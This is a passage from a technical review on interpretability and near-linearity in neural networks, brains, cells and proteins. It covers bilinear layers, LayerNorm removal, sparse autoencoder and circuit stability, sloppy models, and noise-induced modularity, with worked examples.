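(w·x)(v·x) = Σᵢⱼ wᵢvⱼxᵢxⱼ

An observer can therefore calculate the coefficient of every interaction from the weights, without running the network on any data. With 1,000 inputs, however, each output has 500,500 coefficients. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, simplify them by eigendecomposition. If a symmetric matrix Q holds the coefficients for one output, then

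xᵀQx = Σₖ λₖ(uₖ·x)²

Each term squares the activity along one direction, uₖ, and multiplies the result by a strength, λₖ. For example, the product x₁x₂ equals ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)², so it has two directions, with strengths of equal size and opposite sign. If only a few strengths are large, their directions describe the output well.

Pearce and colleagues found interpretable structure of this kind in toy tasks, image classification and language modelling, and report that bilinear layers perform competitively with standard ones. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) adds that the features looked more interpretable when training included noise and weight decay, which keeps weights small. The analysis is exact for one layer. However, two bilinear layers in a row produce products of four inputs, and three produce products of eight, so a deep model can have a very long description even if each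 layer is readable.

### Removing layer normalisation

Layer normalisation is another source of nonlinearity in transformers. It subtracts the average from a list of activations and divides by their standard deviation, which keeps their scale steady. Suppose an attention head writes (2, −2, 0, 0) to a residual stream with four channels. Normalisation turns this into (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0). If an MLP block then adds (0, 0, 4, −4) to the residual stream, normalising the sum gives (0.63, −0.63, 1.26, −1.26). The head's normalised signal has shrunk by more than half, although the MLP block wrote only to other channels.

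Baroni and Schaeffer (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed all the LayerNorm layers from every GPT-2 model by training the models further. The loss of the largest, GPT-2 XL, rose by only 0.03, which raises its perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between) by about 3 per cent. The amount of text needed for this training grew more slowly than the number of weights, so the method may be practical for larger models.

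Removing normalisation helps with attribution, which divides a model's output among its parts. A transformer's score for each possible next token is a weighted sum of the final residual stream, which is itself the sum of what each head and block adds to it. Without normalisation, the score splits exactly into these direct contributions. Normalisation makes the split valid only while the scale stays fixed, and removing one part changes the scale for all the others. Parts also affect the output indirectly, through later attention heads and MLP blocks. These are still nonlinear, so attribution of indirect effects remains approximate.

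The edited model may also work differently from the original. Baroni and Schaeffer confirmed that GPT-2's "confidence neurons" are inactive in the versions without normalisation. A correct explanation of the edited model could therefore omit a mechanism that the original uses.

### How linear are trained transformers?

Some researchers have argued that ordinary transformers are close to linear. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) found that trained attention layers in small models behaved much like linear ones. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (2024), Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues compared the activations before and after each layer in models such as GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM. The relationship was almost perfectly linear, with a similarity score of 0.99.

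Much of this similarity comes from the residual stream. A layer adds its output g(h) to its input activations h, so the next layer receives h + g(h). If g(h) is a tenth as long as h and at right angles to it, h alone accounts for 99 per cent of the squared length of the sum, however nonlinear g is. Razzhigaev and colleagues report that linearity decreases when the residual part is removed, which they attribute to the small size of the layers' own outputs. They also found that removing some of the most linear blocks, or replacing them with linear approximations, did not significantly affect performance. This is better evidence of approximately linear computation, though only in those blocks.

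Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, measured how linear MLP blocks are without the residual part. For each block in three small language models, he calculated the best linear approximation and its R², the share of the output's variance it explained on new text. He then replaced the block with its approximation. The table shows R² and the resulting rise in perplexity for the first two blocks.

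| Model | First block, R² | Rise in perplexity | Second block, R² | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.79 | 2.6 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.92 | 52 | 0.45 | 63 |
| llama-160m | 0.96 | 76 | 0.47 | 19 |

GPT-2 and Pythia-160m are the same size and use the same nonlinear function, so the differences between them must come from training. Within GPT-2, R² ranged from 0.22 to 0.996. Each model's profile hardly changed when Whipp used a novel or a book of mathematical puzzles instead of Wikipedia text.

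A high R² does not guarantee that a linear approximation is good enough. The first block of llama-160m is 96 per cent linear by this measure, but replacing it with its linear approximation nearly triples the model's perplexity. Later layers may depend on the small part of the output that the approximation gets wrong. R² can also be high because of a single output. If one output has a variance of 1,000 and ten others each have a variance of 1, predicting only the first gives an R² of 0.99. GPT-2's most linear block, for example, has an overall R² of 0.996, but the median R² for its individual outputs is only 0.16.

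Whipp added a small bilinear term to each linear approximation, and R² usually rose by less than 0.01. This suggests that the nonlinear remainder does not consist of simple products and that ordinary blocks probably lack a short bilinear description, although he tested only one small type of term. He also examined two blocks of a model with 1.1 billion weights, where linear approximations explained 4 to 7 per cent of the variance. Two blocks are too few to establish a trend with size, but these results do not support the idea that larger transformers are nearly linear.

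### Linear models of brain activity

Individual neurons are nonlinear, and many neuroscientists have assumed that an accurate model of the whole brain must be nonlinear too. Nozari, Bertolero and colleagues (2020), in *Is the brain macroscopically linear?*, tested this assumption using brain scans (fMRI) of 700 people at rest and recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of 122 others. Their simplest model predicts the change in activity from one moment to the next:

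y(t) − y(t−1) = Wy(t−1) + e(t)

The list y(t) contains the activity of each region, W contains the influence of every region on every other, and e(t) is the error. The scans were divided into 116 regions, so W has 13,456 entries. Some of the linear models also used activity from earlier moments. The nonlinear models in the comparison included several kinds of neural network and models based on the biology of neuron populations.

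Linear models best predicted new data from the same person, for both scans and electrode recordings. They also left the least structure in the errors and took at most about a tenth as long to fit. A high R² alone would have been weak evidence for a model, because on the electrode recordings, predicting that activity would stay the same already gave a median R² above 0.97, and one of the neural networks did no better.

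Nozari and colleagues could not test every possible nonlinear model, but they could estimate the best possible predictor of any kind for predicting one region of a brain scan from another. A linear predictor did just as well. The result applies only to people at rest. The researchers expect nonlinear effects during demanding tasks, if only because signals eventually reach a ceiling.

### Averaging, noise and scarce data

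Nozari and colleagues then asked how nonlinear neurons could produce such linear data. In simulations, they gave each unit a random input x and the output y = tanh(x), an S-shaped curve. They found four ways in which this curve could disappear:

- **Averaging over units.** The average output became a linear function of the average input with only about five independent units. Simulated spiking neurons needed between 100 and 10,000.
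- **Averaging over time.** Smoothing the signals had a similar effect. Blood flow, which fMRI measures, responds slowly and so smooths neural activity.
- **Measurement noise.** Noise as strong as the signal hid the curve completely, even without averaging.
- **Scarce data.** With about 1,000 samples and 40 or more inputs, their best nonlinear method predicted no better than a linear one. Just two values for each of 40 inputs give about a trillion combinations.

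Averaging over many units can make a nonlinear relationship approximately linear because many different sets of inputs have the same average, and their deviations from a straight line cancel out. Averaging can also erase a relationship. If each unit computes y = x² and inputs are equally likely to be positive or negative, each input determines its output exactly, but across many independent units the average input is almost no help in predicting the average output.

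Averaging changes the relationship itself, so a linear rule for regional activity can be correct even though it reveals little about individual neurons. Noise and scarce data only hide nonlinearity that better recordings could reveal. Nozari and colleagues think all four effects act together in real data, so their comparison can't show how much of the linearity comes from the brain itself. Linear models also did better when they divided the scans more finely, but even the smallest part of a scan averages over many neurons.

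Averaging over units also requires that the units are not all strongly correlated. An intervention that made neurons fire together could break the linear rule, and an observer most needs to predict the effects of interventions. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that brains might be approximately linear. There is therefore some support for this in large regions at rest, but not in the circuits inside them.

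### Predicting the effects of changing genes

Cells offer a more direct test of additivity, because researchers can change two genes separately and then together. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, used data from human cancer cells in which other researchers had raised the activity of 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. Their additive model predicts the activity of all the other genes as

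y(A and B) = y(A) + y(B) − y(neither)

The model adds effects on the logarithm of a gene's activity, so if changing A doubles the activity and changing B triples it, the model predicts that changing both will multiply it by six. It uses no data from the pairs. Seven deep-learning models were trained on all the single changes and half of the pairs, but all had substantially larger errors than the additive model on the remaining pairs.

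The deep models may have learned badly, so this does not prove that cells are additive. For most genes, three of them made the same prediction whatever the researchers had changed. The number of interactions, meaning clear deviations from additivity, is better evidence. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, or about 4 per cent. Noise could have hidden smaller interactions, and the measurements were averages over many cells. None of the deep models predicted the interactions better than a model that assumed the cell would not change.

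Other researchers have confirmed that simple methods are hard to beat. *Systema* reports that averages of the training data performed about as well as established models on ten datasets, and Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*, found that a simple baseline did better than deep learning. But many of these tests involve changing genes that were never changed in the training data. A baseline that always predicts the average can do well on such tests because most changes have similar effects, so its success doesn't show whether the effects are additive. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* describes the comparison as undecided because deep models do better on some newer measures.

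### Additivity in proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, with 20 possibilities at each position, so four positions allow 160,000 variants. *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships* describes a model of four positions in the protein GB1. The model has one constant, 80 effects for single amino acids and 2,400 for pairs. These 2,481 parameters explain 82 per cent of the variance in how well the variants bind to an antibody.

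Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, reanalysed 20 such datasets. They defined the effect of an amino acid as the average function of all variants that have it, minus the average of all variants. They added up the effects to get a score s, then converted it into the measured function with an S-shaped curve:

y = L + (U − L)/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

L and U are the lowest and highest values that the protein can reach or the experiment can measure. With limits of 0 and 1, raising s from −1 to 1 raises y from 0.27 to 0.73, but raising it from −6 to −4 raises y by less than 0.02. Without the curve, a model would need many interactions to account for the much smaller effect of the same change in a poorly functioning protein. The table shows the median share of variance that each model explained in variants left out of the fit.

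| Effects in the model | Without the curve | With the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Single and pairwise | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Up to three-way | 0.95 | 0.98 |

In all but one dataset, between 6 and 44 terms were enough to explain 90 per cent of the variance. In *The genetic architecture of protein stability*, Faure, Martí-Aranda and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion for some proteins by sampling from more than 10¹⁰ possible variants.

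Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), whose own work produced some of the 20 datasets, dispute what these percentages mean in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*. They argue that interactions among many positions can be common and important while adding little to the variance explained. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose a protein works only if it has three particular changes, with two options at each position. No single change or pair of changes makes the original protein work. But when effects are averaged over all eight variants, single effects explain 43 per cent of the variance, and single and pairwise effects together explain 86 per cent. A model without three-way interactions would look successful even though the mechanism is entirely a three-way interaction.

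Dupic and colleagues also warn that the S-shaped curve can hide real interactions. They simulated a protein with single effects, four pairwise interactions and no curve. When they fitted only the single effects, the errors looked as if a curve were missing. They recommend using a curve only when there is a biochemical reason to expect one or the measurements have reached their limits.

The disagreement is partly about what an observer wants to predict. Park and colleagues' averages work well for a typical variant. Someone tracing a protein's evolution one change at a time needs the effects of changes to a particular protein, where rare interactions can decide which paths are possible. The datasets also varied only 3 to 16 positions in each protein, so they probably tested additivity within one overall shape. Some other biological sequences are less additive. *Inference and Visualization of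 Complex Genotype–Phenotype Maps* reports a typical interaction of 0.21, compared with a typical single effect of 0.26, in a nine-letter sequence that controls how much protein a gene produces.

Even when a few single effects explain nearly all the variance, finding them can take many measurements. In one of Park and colleagues' antibody datasets, ten effects accounted for 90 per cent of the variance, but identifying them computationally took data on more than 16,000 randomly chosen variants. Of the 65,536 possible variants, 99.9 per cent showed no measurable binding and so provided almost no information. In another antibody dataset of the same size, where nearly all variants gave usable measurements, 99 variants were enough.

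## Noise as a limit on what an observer can learn

Even a system with a short description can take many measurements to understand if the measurements are noisy. Noise can hide structure, for example by making a curved relationship look straight, but more often it increases the number of measurements needed to find the structure.

The remedy for variation in measurements depends on its source. Better instruments reduce measurement noise, but not the system's intrinsic noise. A neuron may fire 8 spikes the first time an animal sees a picture and 13 the second time, and a perfect instrument would record both numbers. Repeating the measurement reveals the average response despite both kinds of noise. But individuals also differ from each other, as do networks trained from different random starting points, and repeated measurements of one individual or network do not average out these differences.

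Suppose the average responses of different animals have a variance of 4, and single trials vary around each animal's average with a variance of 10. An estimate of the species' average from 1,000 trials on one animal has a variance of 4 + 10/1,000, or 4.01. Ten trials on each of ten animals give a variance of 4/10 + 10/100, or 0.5, with a tenth as many trials. If half the animals do a task one way and half another way, even a precise average may describe neither group.

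### The cost in trials

The number of spikes a neuron fires in a fixed period often has a variance close to its mean, as in a Poisson process, where events occur independently at a steady rate. Suppose a neuron fires about 10 spikes for each of two pictures, with a variance of 10, and the true averages differ by 2. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level, an observer needs

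n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × 10/2² ≈ 39

trials per picture, or about 40. A difference of 1 spike would take 157. Interactions cost more, because the noise of four conditions affects the estimate. Detecting an interaction of 2 spikes between two inputs takes about 79 trials per condition, or 316 in total, compared with 80 for a single effect of the same size. An observer with few trials may therefore conclude that effects add up simply because the interactions were too small to detect.

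Noise also limits how well a perfect model can score. Suppose the neuron's true average response varies between pictures with a variance of 5, and each trial adds noise with a variance of 10. A model that predicted every true average exactly would explain only 5/(5 + 10), or 33 per cent, of the variance in single trials. This maximum is the noise ceiling. A model that explains 30 per cent of the variance in single trials has reached nine-tenths of this ceiling, even though its score looks low. Averaging 10 trials per picture raises the ceiling to 83 per cent, and averaging 40 raises it to 95 per cent.

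The ceiling depends on what the experimenter records. If some of the variation between trials follows the animal's alertness, a model that also receives a measure of alertness can exceed a ceiling calculated from repeated pictures alone. Reaching the ceiling also does not show that a model has the right mechanism, since different mechanisms can produce the same averages.

Recording more cells helps less than it might seem to if their noise is correlated. For N cells that each have a noise variance of σ² and a correlation of ρ with every other cell,

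variance of the average = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

The table gives this variance when σ² is 10.

| Cells | Independent noise | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.009 |

If the noise in different cells has a pairwise correlation of 0.1, the variance of their average never falls below a tenth of one cell's variance, so averaging a thousand cells is no better than averaging ten independent ones. More trials still help if the shared noise changes from trial to trial. Combining the cells differently may also help. If one cell's activity is s + e and another's is −s + e, where s is the signal and e the shared noise, subtracting the second from the first removes the noise and leaves 2s, whereas averaging them removes the signal.

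### Two colours in one cell

In 2002, Michael Elowitz and colleagues put two copies of the same process in one cell to find out why genetically identical bacteria contain different amounts of a protein. They used two copies because experimenters can't rerun a cell's history to see what else could have happened by chance.

*Quantifying Intrinsic and Extrinsic Variability in Stochastic Gene Expression Models* (Singh and Soltani, 2013) defines extrinsic noise as variation due to differences between cells, such as their size or their stage in the cell cycle. Intrinsic noise is the remaining variation, which typically comes from the randomness of chemical reactions. "Intrinsic" here refers to the expression of one gene, not to the whole cell.

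Elowitz and colleagues gave *E. coli* two genes for fluorescent proteins of different colours. *Inferring extrinsic noise from single-cell gene expression data using approximate Bayesian computation* describes how they matched the genes: both had the same promoter, the stretch of DNA that controls how often a cell reads a gene, and both lay equally far from the point where the bacterium starts to copy its DNA. A cell with plenty of protein-making machinery should be brighter in both colours, whereas a chance event at one gene affects only that gene's colour. If c and y are the two brightnesses, scaled to have the same mean,

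extrinsic variance = covariance of c and y

intrinsic variance = ½ × average of (c − y)²

For example, four cells with brightnesses of (130, 110), (110, 130), (90, 70) and (70, 90) have an extrinsic variance of 300 and an intrinsic variance of 200. These add up to 500, the total variance of each colour.

The experiment showed that intrinsic noise fell steadily as cells read the genes more often, while extrinsic noise was greatest at intermediate levels. Chance events matter less when there are many molecules. A Poisson count with a mean of 100 typically varies by 10 per cent, and one with a mean of 10,000 by 1 per cent.

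The method counts independent errors in measuring the two colours as intrinsic noise, so both colours have to be measured precisely. The size of the intrinsic part also doesn't show which reaction causes it. *Nonidentifiability of the Source of Intrinsic Noise in Gene Expression* concludes that data on single bursts of protein production can't identify the source.

### Good predictions from uncertain parameters

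Biologists often fit a model of a cell's reactions to noisy data, but the fitted parameters may not reveal the mechanism, because different values can fit the data equally well. Suppose the output of two reactions is y = abx, where x is the input and a and b are the strengths of the reactions. If the data show that ab is 6, then a = 2 and b = 3 fit as well as a = 0.1 and b = 60. Both pairs of values correctly predict that halving a will halve the output, but anyone who concluded from the second pair that b is much larger than a could be wrong. If a is set to 1 instead, the first pair predicts an output of 3x and the second predicts 60x.

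*Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) discusses a model of how rat cells respond to growth factors. Earlier researchers had fitted the model's 48 parameters to 68 data points. The 95 per cent confidence interval for every parameter spanned more than a factor of 50, yet the model made usefully precise predictions about interventions, and experiments confirmed some of them.

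To find out whether this was typical, Gutenkunst and colleagues examined 17 published models of processes such as metabolism and daily rhythms. They measured how much a model's behaviour changed when its parameters moved away from their published values. For small relative changes,

change in behaviour ≈ ½ Σₖ λₖuₖ²

where uₖ is the movement along one combination of the parameters' logarithms and λₖ is the model's sensitivity to it. They call combinations with a large λ stiff and those with a small λ sloppy. In the example above, the product ab is stiff, and the ratio a/b is so sloppy that changing it has no effect. In all but one of the 17 models, the largest λ was more than a million times the smallest. For the same change in behaviour, the parameters could therefore move over a thousand times as far in the sloppiest direction as in the stiffest.

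More data may still leave a model's parameters uncertain. Gutenkunst and colleagues considered models that described their systems perfectly, with 100 times as many data points as parameters and an uncertainty of 10 per cent in each data point. They calculated that most of the models would still have many parameters with an uncertainty above 100 per cent. Measuring parameters directly can be even less efficient than fitting them to data, because one imprecise parameter often ruins the predictions. For example, if a model's output is abx, an observer who knows a exactly but b only to within a factor of ten knows the output only to within a factor of ten, whereas fitting the model to data determines the product ab.

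A sloppy model can therefore predict interventions well, which is part of the definition of interpretability, without revealing the strength of any one reaction. It may not offer a compact description either. The stiff combinations often mix many parameters, and the values of λ decrease gradually, so there is no clear cutoff below which an observer could ignore the rest. Gutenkunst and colleagues recommend focusing on predictions instead of parameters. They also assume that each model's list of reactions is correct, which may be uncertain in practice too.

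### Retraining a network

The weights of an artificial network are known exactly, and Lindsay notes that most such networks have no intrinsic noise. Apart from tiny rounding differences, the same input always produces the same activations, so an observer can measure a unit's response in one run, while measuring a neuron's response might take 40 trials. To study correlated noise in a network, researchers would have to add it, and Lindsay warns that how they add it would probably have a large effect on the results.

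But a network trained again with a different random seed, the number that determines its starting weights, may work differently. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 designs of small language model, most of them 50 times. For each attention head in one copy, they found the head with the most similar attention patterns in the same layer of another copy. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated patterns have a similarity above zero, and 0.70 may overstate the agreement. AdamW, a training method that keeps weights small, made the heads in the deeper models more stable across copies with almost no change in performance.

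A copy occasionally uses a different circuit. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a network that was about as accurate as the others but relied on specialised attention in its first layer instead of its second. Larger patterns can be more consistent across copies. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found much the same overall structure in four copies of a small model.

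These differences are between individual copies, so even a correct explanation of one may not apply to another. Explanations that disagree about the same network are more troubling.

### Rerunning the tool

Sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points often find different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to those of a single feature in the other autoencoder. They found that 42 per cent of features were shared in autoencoders with about 33,000 features for a layer of Pythia-160M, and 30 per cent in autoencoders with 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B. Some features that appeared in only one run had convincing verbal explanations. Agreement generally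 falls as dictionaries get larger, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that matches fell from 91.8 per cent with 512 features to 54.5 per cent with 32,768.

Features that fail to reappear when an autoencoder is retrained seem to matter less. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and compared only the decoder directions. On average, a feature had a 75 per cent chance of reappearing in another run. About half reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the runs, and about a tenth in at most 5 per cent. Removing features from the unstable tenth damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones.

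The unstable directions differed between runs, but together they covered nearly the same part of activation space. This resembles a sloppy model, in which the data determine a combination of parameters but not each individual parameter. Stability also distinguishes trained networks from random ones, which the automated scores described earlier do not. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply.

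Instability may affect only some methods. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) twice divided a small transformer's weights into parts, using different random seeds, and found nearly the same input directions both times. But this check targeted only two prompts.

### Changing the prompts or the settings

Circuits depend on the prompts researchers use to find them. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated an automatic search on 100 random resamplings of the prompts, for each of three tasks and three language models. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The average was 0.561. Two circuits of 100 connections each would have that index if they shared about 72.

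Some of this variation comes from the model. In GPT-2 small, the effect of each connection typically varied between prompts by about half its average, even when the researchers measured it exactly. The fast approximations that most searches use varied more, often by more than the average.

The settings of the search can matter even more. In one task, the model had to continue a prompt with a year later than the one mentioned. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of the search found circuits of 10 and 28 connections. The versions differed in how they combined scores across prompts and in what they substituted for removed signals. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, but the two circuits shared only three connections, a Jaccard index of 0.086. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average index is above 0.8 over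 at least 100 resamplings.

Better methods can reduce the variation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, improved the estimate of each connection's effect, which made circuits from different samples more alike or left their similarity about the same. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an overlap above 0.95 between 40 runs of its procedure on ImageNet, even for the ten least stable classes. As with the heat maps of X-rays, however, a stable result may still be wrong.

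Wu and colleagues also found variation that a better search can't remove. In GPT-2 small, circuits for subject-verb agreement formed two groups depending on the sentence template, and the groups shared almost no connections. Averaging over templates could produce a circuit that the model never uses as a whole. Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models did not solve this problem. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in sparser models, but so did circuits for different tasks.

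Some apparent variation comes from how the error is measured. Wu and colleagues measured a circuit's error as |1 − Q′/Q|, where Q is the effect of a change in the prompt on the full model's output and Q′ is its effect on the circuit's output. If Q is 0.50 and Q′ is 0.45, the error is 0.1. If Q is 0.01 and Q′ is 0.06, the error is 5, although Q′ differs from Q by 0.05 in both cases. One prompt had an error of around 20, and they attribute such extreme values mainly to a small Q.

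Coarser descriptions tend to be more stable. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) searched for circuits in the protein model ESM-3 with five seeds. Of the 180 attention heads that appeared in any circuit, 149 appeared in at least four, compared with 3,394 of 9,461 neurons. *CircuitSteer* (2026) reports that circuits from two samples of text had Jaccard indices of 0.58 to 0.77, but the steering directions derived from them had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97. As in the sloppy models, the effect of an intervention can be well determined even when the individual parts are not.

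More prompts would reduce sampling error but might not lead to a single explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that several algorithms could match the same network. Méloux and colleagues caution that unstable circuits alone do not prove that several explanations fit, because too few prompts or a poor approximation could also make circuits unstable.

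## Noise as a cause of a system's structure

Noise can also change a system's structure. Training a network with noisy units favours solutions that still work when the activations are slightly wrong, and these may be organised differently from those learned without noise. This could be another reason why Lillicrap and Kording list noise among the things that might make brains easier to interpret.

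### Noise that grows with activity

In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained small networks on a task with four independent parts. Each network received four numbers, x₁ to x₄, drawn independently between −2 and 2, and had to output f₁(x₁), f₂(x₂), f₃(x₃) and f₄(x₄), where each f was a different, randomly generated curve. The networks had three fully connected hidden layers of 32 units. A network could solve this task with four separate channels, but many more solutions mix the inputs in the early layers and separate them again later. Networks trained without noise learned a mixed solution.

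The researchers then added random noise to the activation h of every hidden unit during training, with

noise variance = σ²|h|ᵅ

If α is 0, the noise is additive, so its size does not depend on the unit's activation. If α is 1, the variance is proportional to the activation, as it is in a Poisson process and roughly in many neurons. If α is 2, the noise is multiplicative, so its typical size is a fixed percentage of the activation. In the main experiments σ was 0.1, so a unit with an activation of 4 had noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4, depending on α.

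The networks developed four modules when α was 1 or 2, but not when the noise was additive. Qian and colleagues identified the modules from the eigenvalues of a graph Laplacian. A linear network that learned to copy its four inputs stayed densely mixed even when α was 2.

### What the noise adds to the loss

The reason for the difference between α = 0 and the other values can be worked out for the last hidden layer. Suppose an output unit has an error of r without noise. If hidden unit i has noise ηᵢ and is connected to the output with weight wᵢ, the squared error becomes (r + Σwᵢηᵢ)². The noise averages zero and is independent between units, so all the cross terms disappear on average:

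expected squared error = r² + σ² Σ wᵢ²|hᵢ|ᵅ

With several outputs, wᵢ² becomes Wᵢ, the sum of the unit's squared outgoing weights. Training with noise is therefore equivalent to training without noise but with a penalty of σ² Σ Wᵢ|hᵢ|ᵅ. When α is 0, |hᵢ|ᵅ is always 1, so the penalty is σ² times the sum of the squared outgoing weights, which is weight decay.

A network that copies two inputs to two outputs through two linear hidden units has both unmixed and mixed solutions, so it can be used to test which kind each penalty favours. In the unmixed solution, h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂. In the mixed solution, h₁ = 0.71(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = 0.71(x₁ − x₂), and the outgoing weights undo the mixing. Each hidden unit's squared outgoing weights add up to 1 in both solutions (1² + 0² in the unmixed one, 0.71² + 0.71² in the mixed one). The table gives each penalty divided by σ².

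| Noise | Inputs (1, 0), unmixed | Inputs (1, 0), mixed | Inputs (1, 1), unmixed | Inputs (1, 1), mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| α = 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 |
| α = 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Additive noise does not favor either solution during training. Multiplicative noise doesn't either in this linear network, because a rotation never changes the sum of the squared activations. This is consistent with the failure of the linear network at α = 2. At α = 1, the unmixed solution is better when only one input is active, and the mixed solution is better when both are equally active.

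Qian and colleagues tested the first of these cases. They trained a linear network with Poisson-like noise on examples in which only one of the four inputs was nonzero, and the network became modular. But in their main experiment all four inputs varied at once. For two inputs spread evenly between −2 and 2, the average penalty at α = 1 is 2 for the unmixed solution and about 1.89 for the mixed one, so in a linear network the noise would slightly favour mixing. The modules in the main experiment must therefore depend on the units' nonlinearity.

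A likely explanation is that undoing nonlinear mixing requires large signals to cancel out, which noise that grows with activity penalizes. A ReLU unit that receives x₁ + x₂ switches on at a point that depends on both inputs. The first output must not depend on x₂, so other units have to cancel the unwanted part. Suppose two units both have an activation of 5, and their outgoing weights are 1 and −1. Together they contribute nothing to the output, but they add 10 to the penalty at α = 1 and 50 at α = 2. Under additive noise they would add 2, however active they were. Qian and colleagues also predicted that nonlinear functions that flatten out at high values would weaken the effect, and networks with two such functions, tanh and the sigmoid, did become less modular.

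### A penalty without the noise

Because the noise acts like a penalty, Qian and colleagues could leave it out and train with the penalty directly. For deep networks, they added up the penalties of all the layers and ignored how the noise in one layer would spread through the next. This simplified version still produced modules, with an α of 1 or 2, but weight decay did not. In a shallow linear network, an L1 penalty on the weights gave sparse connections without modules, whereas a penalty derived from Poisson-like noise gave modules with dense connections inside them. Sparsity and modularity, which are hard to separate in many of the experiments described earlier, each occurred without the other here.

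Penalising activity alone also produced modules, but it left some units permanently inactive. Weighting the activity by the outgoing connections avoids this, because a unit with tiny outgoing weights adds almost nothing to the penalty and can become active again.

The researchers also rotated two of the four variables by 45 degrees, either before or after the network had to apply the curves. When the rotation came first, the network mixed the two inputs in its first layer and kept four separate channels from there on. When it came last, the channels stayed separate until the final layer. The modules therefore matched the variables in which the task separates, even when those variables were not the inputs. If this holds for other tasks, the wiring could show where a network has to combine information.

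### The price in accuracy and data

Stronger noise makes a network more modular but less accurate. In small networks trained with multiplicative noise, the error rose with the noise level σ even though Qian and colleagues tested the networks without noise. Their main experiments used σ = 0.1, close to the point where the two effects balanced. They propose the penalty partly to get modules without the slow learning and lost performance that too much noise causes.

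The amount of data needed to discover the modules grew exponentially with the number of functions, D, and the penalty does not reduce it. To learn that an output doesn't depend on some input, a network needs training examples close enough together to show the effect of a small change in that input. If each input's range is m times this spacing, there are mᴰ small regions to fill, and each needs a number of examples proportional to D. With m = 4, going from four functions to eight would multiply the required examples by 512. A learner that knew in advance which input belonged to which output would need only about as many examples as for a single function.

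So noise may be a poor way for a single network or animal to discover modules in a complicated task. Qian and colleagues suggest that evolution produced much of the modular structure in brains, where many modular circuits form before or soon after birth. Their experiments don't test this explanation.

They measured structure, resistance to noise and generalisation, but not interpretability. In the simplest task the wiring is easy to read anyway, because each module connects one input to one output. A further experiment comes closer to a test of what modules offer an observer. The task was to learn a bell-shaped function of two inputs,

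f(x₁, x₂) = exp(−2(x₁² + x₂²))

from examples in which the inputs had the same sign. Networks with a separate module for each input usually also gave correct answers when the signs differed, and fully connected networks did not. Each module's output was a quadratic curve, as the formula requires, apart from its scale and a constant. An observer could have recovered the formula's parts by plotting two internal signals. However, the researchers had built these modules in by hand, and two or three networks in 20 found a different function that fitted the training examples equally well.

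### Sparse codes from noisy inputs

Noise in the data can make activations sparse. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) trained a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units to remove noise of constant size from small colour photographs. The more noise they added, the fewer units were active on any one image, although training did not penalise units for being active.

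Much of this is due to the ReLU. Suppose the noise reaching a unit has a standard deviation of 1. If the unit's summed input would be 0 without noise, its average output is 0.40. The average falls to 0.08 if the sum would be −1, and to 0.0004 if it would be −3. A unit far below its threshold therefore blocks nearly all the noise, while one far above it passes the noise on in full. In the trained networks, most units stayed well below the threshold, and each rose far above it for a few images. Units with similar incoming weights also receive similar noise, so their errors add up, which favours units that specialise in different things. Networks with sigmoid or tanh units, whose output also levels off at high input, generally did not become sparse.

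Many units in the networks trained on raw pixels learned to respond to striped patches, as V1 neurons do, or to a spot with a contrasting surround. But Bricken and colleagues compared these units with biological cells only by eye. They measured how many units were active, and they mention easier interpretation as a possible benefit but did not test it.

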